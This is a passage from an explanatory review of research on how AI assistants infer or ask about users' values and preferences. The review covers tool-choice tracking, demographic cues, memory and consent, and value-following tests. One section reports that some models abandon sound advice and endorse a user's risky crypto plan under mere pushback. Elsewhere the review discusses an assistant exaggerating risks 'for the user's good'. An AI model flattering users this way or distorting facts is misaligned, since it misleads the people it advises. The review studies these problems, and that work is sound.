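3. The language model checks whether the user has named a particular tool, and if so, that choice wins.

The simulated users made 500 requests each, about 50 per subject. For users with one fixed favourite per subject, the system using GPT-5.2 then chose correctly 87% of the time. GPT-5.2 alone chose correctly 65% of the time when its prompt contained the full count of past successes, and 24% with no history. For users whose choices varied, the system was correct 47% of the time, compared with 39% for GPT-5.2 alone with the full count and 25% with no history. A small program is evidently better than a language model at keeping track of which choices have succeeded.

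The advantage shrinks once requests contain hints. In a version with the smaller model Qwen3-30B and users whose choices varied, Gan and colleagues rewrote some requests to describe what the wanted tool could do. When a third of the ordinary requests had such hints, the system and a language model that saw five recent successes each scored about 51%. When two-thirds had hints, the system scored 56% and the language model 72%. When all of them did, the language model scored 93% without any history, compared with 63% for the separate statistics.

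Both approaches have trouble with a cold start. Despite the paper's title, its statistics come only from the user's own record, with no pooled prior, so they can't support any inferences at first. The language model can use hints immediately, but a message about a parent's falls may contain none about values. The three tests don't measure values either. A system can learn where someone keeps eggs, or that they own a cat, without learning how much weight they would give a parent's safety.

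### Answers that change with a guessed identity

Language models also respond to hints about who the user is, even when identity should make no difference. By 2024, one experiment had found that models recommended harsher sentences for defendants whose posts were in African American English than for those whose posts were in standard American English. Another had found no significant effect of dialect on models' suggestions of where to live or study.

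Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, used real conversations instead of invented cues. They added a new question, such as whether to see a doctor about a symptom, to the end of each of 8,011 conversations between people and chatbots from the PRISM dataset. The correct answer never depended on the user's identity, but Llama 3 answered a little under half of the medical questions differently for Black and white users. In some areas, both models tested gave different answers to over half of the questions depending on the user's ethnicity or gender.

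Those percentages count statistically detectable differences, and with thousands of conversations even tiny differences can be detectable. For medical and legal advice, Kearney and colleagues also picked the questions on which each model was least certain, whose answers are easiest to change. The consistent shifts across whole topics were much smaller. For ethnicity and gender, they were roughly 0.1 or less in log-odds, enough to move a 50% chance of a "yes" by 2 or 3 points, and at most hundreds of dollars in suggested salaries.

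A larger experiment suggests that models respond more to the type of cue than to the demographic group it signals. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) ran 14.8 million prompts through three models, including GPT-5.2. They signalled race by name, dialect, conversation history or an outright statement, and recorded how each cue changed the answers.

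When the type of cue was the same, the changes for Black and white users were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.98. When different types of cue signalled the same group, the correlation was only 0.66. Names and conversation histories produced little or no average difference between Black and white users. Dialect and stated identity often produced one, but its direction could vary. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, some cues made answers more favourable to Black users and others made them less favourable.

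Age also seems to matter little on average. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) includes a table of 90 comparisons between age groups. Only two show a difference of 0.02 or more on the paper's scale, and the larger difference is 0.039. Both came from questions about benefits in which the user had stated their age.

These results give little reason to expect that a name will change an assistant's answer much. They also give no reason to think that a model's reaction to dialect reflects the user's values, which demographics predict poorly anyway. However, all the questions had short factual or numerical answers, and a model has more room to adjust an open-ended answer about care. *Biased or Personalized?* (2026) found that personal information could change both the structure of the code a model wrote and the look of the resulting software, changes a user might never notice.

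### How a wrong guess sustains itself

When an assistant acts on a guess about a user, it influences the evidence it sees next. Suppose it guesses that the user puts safety first, so it discusses only care homes and leaves out the other option. The user then asks what care homes cost. Among people who have read about both options, suppose safety-first users are twice as likely to ask this, so the assistant counts the question as 2 to 1 evidence for safety. But this user has read only about care homes, and both kinds of user would then be equally likely to ask about the cost, so the question isn't evidence for either.

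After three such follow-ups, the assistant's odds for safety have grown from 4 to 1 to 32 to 1, or 97%. If the user then mentions the forty years in the house, the assistant still puts the probability of safety first at 91%. Without the three mistaken updates, it would have been 57%. The assistant can avoid this error by accounting for what it showed, $s$, and using $P(b \mid v, s)$ instead of $P(b \mid v)$. It also has to show both options sometimes, because otherwise the follow-ups give no evidence about which one the user values more.

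The second remedy made a large difference in one of Gan and colleagues' tests, in which every simulated user got new preferences halfway through. The version of their system that always chose the tool with the best record kept relying on old successes, and its final accuracy was 30%, compared with 42% when preferences stayed the same. The version with a bonus for seldom-tried tools scored 42% when preferences changed and 46% when they didn't.

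In Biechy and colleagues' model, a user who discounts bad outcomes may also settle on a poor option and never leave it. After 1,000 choices, such users had lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones. Biechy and colleagues warn that an assistant that agrees with a user's assumptions can make this worse, because the user then sees less evidence against them. If the assistant also treats the user's persistence as a sign of what they value, the user's mistake and the assistant's reinforce each other.

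### Memory, connected accounts and consent

Assistants increasingly carry information from one conversation to the next, as ChatGPT does with its Memory feature. Gan and colleagues describe a similar design in the coding assistant Claude Code and the personal agent OpenClaw, which save facts about the user and add them to the language model's context when it makes a decision. A new user's memory starts empty, but some services let people import memories from another assistant or connect an email account or calendar.

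From such data, an assistant can learn within minutes roughly what it would otherwise learn about a user over a long period of use. A calendar might show weekly visits to the parent, which is useful to know but consistent with either set of values. Emails to a sibling might state the user's view outright, but they would also contain the sibling's opinions and the parent's medical details, which neither person agreed to share with the assistant.

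Consent to storage doesn't settle what an assistant may infer. A user who can delete a saved note that their mother lives alone can't easily delete a guess that the model makes afresh from their wording each time, because the guess isn't written down. Kearney and colleagues point out that such guesses are automatic and hidden, which makes the resulting bias harder to detect than bias based on stated identity. Keeping preference statistics on the user's device, as Gan and colleagues do, reduces what a company has to store, but the remote language model still reads each request.

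Researchers know little about how personalisation based on inferences about users affects them over time. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed users of personalised models, but the models were told to use only the information provided and not to speculate further about the person. It describes the lack of evidence on the effects of such speculation as an important gap, and adds that personalisation based on email, browsing history and calendars may affect users differently from the conversation summaries and questionnaires it tested.

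Putting the inferred preference into words improved the plans in Xu and colleagues' tests. It would also let a user challenge the guess before the assistant acted on it.

### Asking and inferring compared

| | Asking | Inferring |
|---|---|---|
| User effort | Reading and answering each question | None at first, but a wrong guess may need correcting |
| Data needed | One accurate reply can settle a known trade-off | Three demonstrations for Xu and colleagues; about three cues spread over 32 conversations for Hu and colleagues, with poor results; about 50 requests per subject for Gan and colleagues |
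| Typical error | The user replies carelessly or is unsure, or the question misses what matters to them | The behaviour had another cause, such as cost, habit or what the assistant had shown |
| Visibility to the user | The user sees the question and can decline to answer | Usually hidden unless the assistant states its guess |
| Effect on minority users | They can overrule the majority default at once if the question covers their concern | Weak evidence often fails to outweigh the prior, so they keep getting the majority's answer |

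## Do findings about how people like answers written carry over to their values?

Most results so far concern how people like answers written, or which products and journeys they choose. Li and colleagues acknowledge that PrefDisco, one of the tests behind these results, also leaves out the risks of flattering users and adapting to them too much.

The formulas carry over, because Bayes' rule and shrinkage work the same way whatever a preference is about, but the numbers that go into them may not. In the GATE experiments, for instance, a language model's questions helped less when the task was a moral judgment than when it was choosing articles, and simulated users were a poorer guide to real people.

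### A test with measured values

Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested directly whether models can follow a person's values. They used the answers of 959 people, a nationally representative US sample, to the Portrait Values Questionnaire. It contains 57 short descriptions of people, three for each of Schwartz's 19 values, and respondents rate from 1 to 6 how similar each person is to them. The score for a value is the average of its three ratings, $\bar x_v$, minus the respondent's own average across all the values:

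$$u_v = \bar x_v - \frac{1}{19}\sum_{v'} \bar x_{v'}$$

This centring matters because some people give high ratings to everything. Someone who averages 5.0 overall and rates security 5.3 gets a security score of 0.3. Someone who averages 3.5 and rates security 4.5 gets 1.0. Security therefore counts as a higher priority for the second person, even though they gave it a lower rating than the first did.

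From the 959 profiles, Poole and Jahanbakhsh picked 152 that were as different from one another as possible, eight for each value that could rank highest. Rare priorities therefore count as much as common ones in the results. Language models wrote 1,501 dilemmas that set two values against each other. In one, an artist has to choose between a six-month residency and staying to help elderly neighbours and a sister with newborn twins. The main test used 132 dilemmas, each answered for all 152 profiles.

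The best methods first worked out which values a dilemma involved. A language model gave each value a relevance of 0, 0.5 or 1, and the system multiplied this by the user's score for that value. Suppose a user scores −0.4 on security, 1.0 on self-direction, 0.6 on caring and 0.8 on tradition. If the first three have a relevance of 1 to the care question and tradition has 0.5, the products are −0.4, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4. The prompt then lists self-direction and caring as priorities and security as something to play down.

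To measure success, another language model rated how strongly each answer expressed each value. The table shows the average correlation between the ranking of the relevant values by these ratings and their ranking in the user's profile, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| What the model had to go on | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
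| Age, gender, ethnicity and politics | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| All 19 values | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Two values to favour and up to two to play down | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| The same, plus steering of the model's internal activity | 0.48 | 0.54 | not tested |
| The same, plus extra training on the favoured values | 0.52 | 0.59 | not tested |

Small models can therefore follow a person's values to some extent, and they do so better when given a few relevant values than the full list. They made almost no use of demographics. Telling them what to play down also helped. When Poole and Jahanbakhsh removed that part of the prompt in a follow-up with Llama, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.30, about the same as with all 19 values.

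The default answers suited some users much better than others. With no information about the user, Llama's correlation was 0.24 for people whose top value was preserving nature and −0.04 for those whose top value was power over others. The strongest method raised these to 0.61 and 0.41, but most of the gap between the groups remained. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that models are trained to be caring and cautious, which makes other priorities harder for them to express.

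Readers noticed a smaller change than the correlations suggest. When 51 people rated how strongly Llama's answers expressed various values, the favoured values averaged 4.62 out of 6 with the two-value prompt and 4.44 without it. People also rated the reasoning only slightly lower after the strongest method (3.9 out of 5, compared with 4.1), although an automatic judge's scores fell more.

The test did not measure whether users were better served. The prompts also required a clear recommendation in two to four sentences, so it is unknown whether personalised advice would have suited people better than a balanced answer.

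Even an accurate profile may not settle a decision. Self-direction, for example, partly means the freedom to choose one's own actions. A user who prizes their own freedom might prefer a care home for a parent because it would spare them daily visits, whatever the parent wants. The assistant would have to ask about the parent to learn how this user weighs the parent's freedom.

### Could a new user answer fewer questions?

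Few people would rate 57 descriptions before asking for advice. Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested only the full questionnaire, but shorter ones exist, such as the European Social Survey's, which uses 21 descriptions to measure ten broader values.

Fewer ratings per value mean more errors in the order of a user's priorities. If a user's true score for self-direction is 1 point higher than for security, and each rating has a noise variance of 1, security will wrongly rank higher 11% of the time with three ratings per value, 16% with two, and 24% with one.

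Leaving out whole values causes a different problem, because centring needs a good estimate of the user's average rating. If the user has rated only one value, its centred score is always zero. A user who rates both security and tradition at 5 may care about both unusually strongly or may just give high ratings. If there is time for only one or two questions, an assistant would probably learn more by asking the user to choose between two care plans.

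A pooled prior could fill in some of the missing scores. In Schwartz's theory, values form a circle in which neighbours share a motivation and distant values conflict. But Wang and colleagues found that these links are loose when they tried to infer one area of a person's values from the others.

### When there is no settled preference to find

The methods so far mostly treat a preference as something the user already has and the assistant must estimate. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people often construct preferences when they face a choice. In their account, a person judges the options by several separate values, tries to weigh those judgments against each other, and then acts.

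Weighing values against each other can fail. Their example is a choice between a democratic country where one risks poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Someone may be unable to say which is better and still not be indifferent. If they were indifferent, a small bonus added to either option would settle the choice, but they might still be stuck.

This is compatible with the evidence that people's values are fairly stable. A user may have cared about both safety and independence for decades but not had to decide how much of one to give up for the other until the parent's second fall.

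If a user's view is unsettled, the wording of a question can influence the reply. More questions with the same wording then help less than they seem to. Let $\sigma^2$ be the ordinary noise in a reply and $\omega^2$ the variance that the choice of wording adds. The average of $n$ replies has an error variance of

$$\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n} \quad\text{with one wording,}\qquad \frac{\omega^2 + \sigma^2}{n} \quad\text{with a new wording each time.}$$

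With $\sigma^2 = 4$ and $\omega^2 = 1$, the error variance after 16 replies is 1.25 if every question uses the same wording and 0.31 if the wording varies. An assistant that ignored the effect of wording would calculate 0.25, which is far too confident if it used only one wording. If a user can't compare the options at all, there is no true value for the estimate to converge on, even with varied questions.

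Preferences also change as people learn what is possible. A user may favour a care home only because they believe they can't afford help at home. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss aiming for what people would want if they were better informed, but consider this only a partial solution. It doesn't cover someone whose values themselves change, for example after adopting a new way of life. Still, it suggests that in a first conversation the assistant could explain the costs and risks of each option before asking which the user prefers.

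Even a clear statement can mislead an assistant that overlooks the reason behind it. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Deep Implicit Preferences by Learning to Reason Defensively*, describe a user who is uncomfortable sharing their real-time location and asks how to keep their family updated. A service that sends a location pin on arrival follows the request literally but still builds a record of the user's movements.

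### Agreement that a user might later regret

A user may also welcome agreement that they would reject on reflection. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, wrote conversations in which a user makes a debatable claim and then insists on it without giving a new reason. In their example, the user wants to put an entire emergency fund into one cryptocurrency. The assistant warns against the plan, but endorses it after the user says the assistant is being too cautious.

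Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view in 73% of 198 such conversations, and GPT-4o in 81% of 100. Annotators judged that only 18% of Claude's revisions and 11% of GPT-4o's were made for good reasons, such as new evidence or a value the user hadn't considered. The models did worst on interpersonal and professional questions and best where they could check the claim against facts.

These percentages come from a small set of prompts designed to apply pressure, and both models are now old. The users never offered new reasons, so the models had little basis for changing what they had said. Annotators also had to count doubtful cases as giving in. The study is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is.

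An assistant that answers first and waits for a correction also has to judge what the correction is evidence of. If a user insists that their mother must stay at home, that is good evidence of what the user wants, and the assistant should usually help plan for it. But it isn't evidence that she is unlikely to fall again. If the assistant also lowered its estimate of that risk, it would please the user but leave them less prepared.

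User ratings can't easily distinguish the two kinds of adjustment, because people may like both. To separate them, a developer could test whether an assistant changes its recommendation when a user states a value but keeps its risk estimate when the user merely repeats a claim.

### Personal values or shared standards

Researchers disagree about how far an assistant should act on a user's values, even if it knew exactly what they were. Poole and Jahanbakhsh argue for following the individual's priorities. A model trained to apply one norm to everybody imposes that norm on users whose values differ, and on Schwartz's account there are no grounds for treating those users' priorities as mistakes.

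Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, object that what people want can be bad for them and for others. People say they want accuracy and honesty but tend to reward answers that agree with them. Some widespread values also harm people who have no say. Kazeev and Phan cite an estimate that about 30% of adults worldwide think raising a child properly requires physical punishment.

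They propose a floor of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness that no user's preferences can override. Above that floor, an assistant should adapt to the user wherever no external benchmark shows one side to be right and advice on either side can respect the floor. They cite reliance on family in old age as something good advice must take into account. The care question therefore lies above the floor, so their proposal leaves the choice between safety and independence to the user.

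Critics could say that the floor itself reflects one culture's values. Kazeev and Phan reply that each part can be checked against something external: accuracy against reality, competence against outcomes, honesty against the model's own beliefs, and lawfulness against the predictable application of rules. This is most convincing for accuracy. It is less convincing for competence, because someone has to decide whether fewer falls or more years at home counts as a successful outcome. Kazeev and Phan accept this and let the user's goal decide, but at a cold start the assistant doesn't know that goal.

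Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject preferences as the target for a different reason: preferences change and conflict, so they often fail to determine what an assistant should do. They would instead hold the assistant to standards for what makes a good assistant, agreed on by the people it affects. Such an assistant wouldn't assume that it knows a user's values or that a preference from one setting applies in another. When a user faces a hard choice, it would help them decide without claiming to know which option is best.

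Kazeev and Phan doubt that agreement is enough, because people with harmful values could write those values into the standards. Minority users may also have little influence over what counts as good assistance. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour giving extra weight, or sometimes a veto, to the people most affected by a decision, which partly addresses both concerns. Their standards govern how to help, so the assistant still has to learn what each user wants.

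The positions have similar implications for a new user with the care question. An assistant that follows individual values has to ask about them or rely on a pooled prior. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' assistant would set out both options and admit that it doesn't know which suits the user. Kazeev and Phan also favour presenting the range of reasonable views. When context is missing, they would allow a default based on location or language, but they think a clarifying question is best. Asking is sensible here, because a default based on the user's country could assume that the family will provide care when this user doesn't want to.

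The positions differ more when the user's wishes conflict with someone else's. Suppose the user asks for help moving their mother into a care home while telling her that it is a short holiday. An assistant that considered only the user's values would help, since even an accurate profile of those values would not include the mother's wishes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' assistant would also have to respect her wishes. Kazeev and Phan's honesty rule mainly restricts what the assistant itself asserts, so it may not determine whether the assistant should help.

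### What a guess about values shouldn't change

A belief about the user's values can reasonably affect what an assistant recommends and which considerations it puts first, but not the facts it states. Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025) show in *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation* that even preferences about presentation can change a model's factual answers. They gave 14 models multiple-choice questions with known answers, with and without a stated preference, such as a wish for concise answers.

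Once the preference was in the prompt, GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, the most reliable models, gave wrong answers to 5% of the questions they had previously answered correctly. For Mistral-7B, the weakest model, the figure was 26%. These rates count only answers that went from right to wrong, so they overstate the net fall in accuracy if other answers improved. A request for brevity could cut short the careful reasoning that some questions needed. Adding irrelevant preferences, such as a user's tastes in travel, had little further effect on accuracy for most models, but made them worse at following the relevant preference.

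One remedy is to answer the question without seeing the user's preferences, then adapt the answer to them in a second step. This cut the share of responses that were wrong or ignored the preference by about a quarter on average, and from 9.0% to 6.5% for Llama-3-70B.

The method needs to change before it can work for advice about values. If the first step recommended a care home, that recommendation would reflect the majority's values, and the second step could only reword it. The first step should instead establish facts that don't depend on the user, such as the risk of another fall, the likely costs and the parent's legal rights. The second step can then use what the assistant knows about the user to recommend a plan.

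The first step should also include safety information, because Dong and colleagues found safety losses after training on users' preferences. A user who values independence most still needs to know that a parent who has fallen twice should have a medical assessment, and may need to know it more than other users do if the parent is to stay at home.

An assistant designed to improve outcomes might also distort the facts for the user's own good, for instance by exaggerating the danger of living alone. Kazeev and Phan rule this out even when the deception would help. Their assistant may choose what to emphasize and what to say first, as an honest doctor does, but may not make anything up.

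Personalised answers can influence users even when they contain nothing false. Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn that advice matched to someone's values is likely to be more persuasive to them, and that a company could use the same profile of their values to sell or campaign. They say such profiles should be used only with informed consent that the user can withdraw, and suggest telling users when an answer has been tailored to their values.
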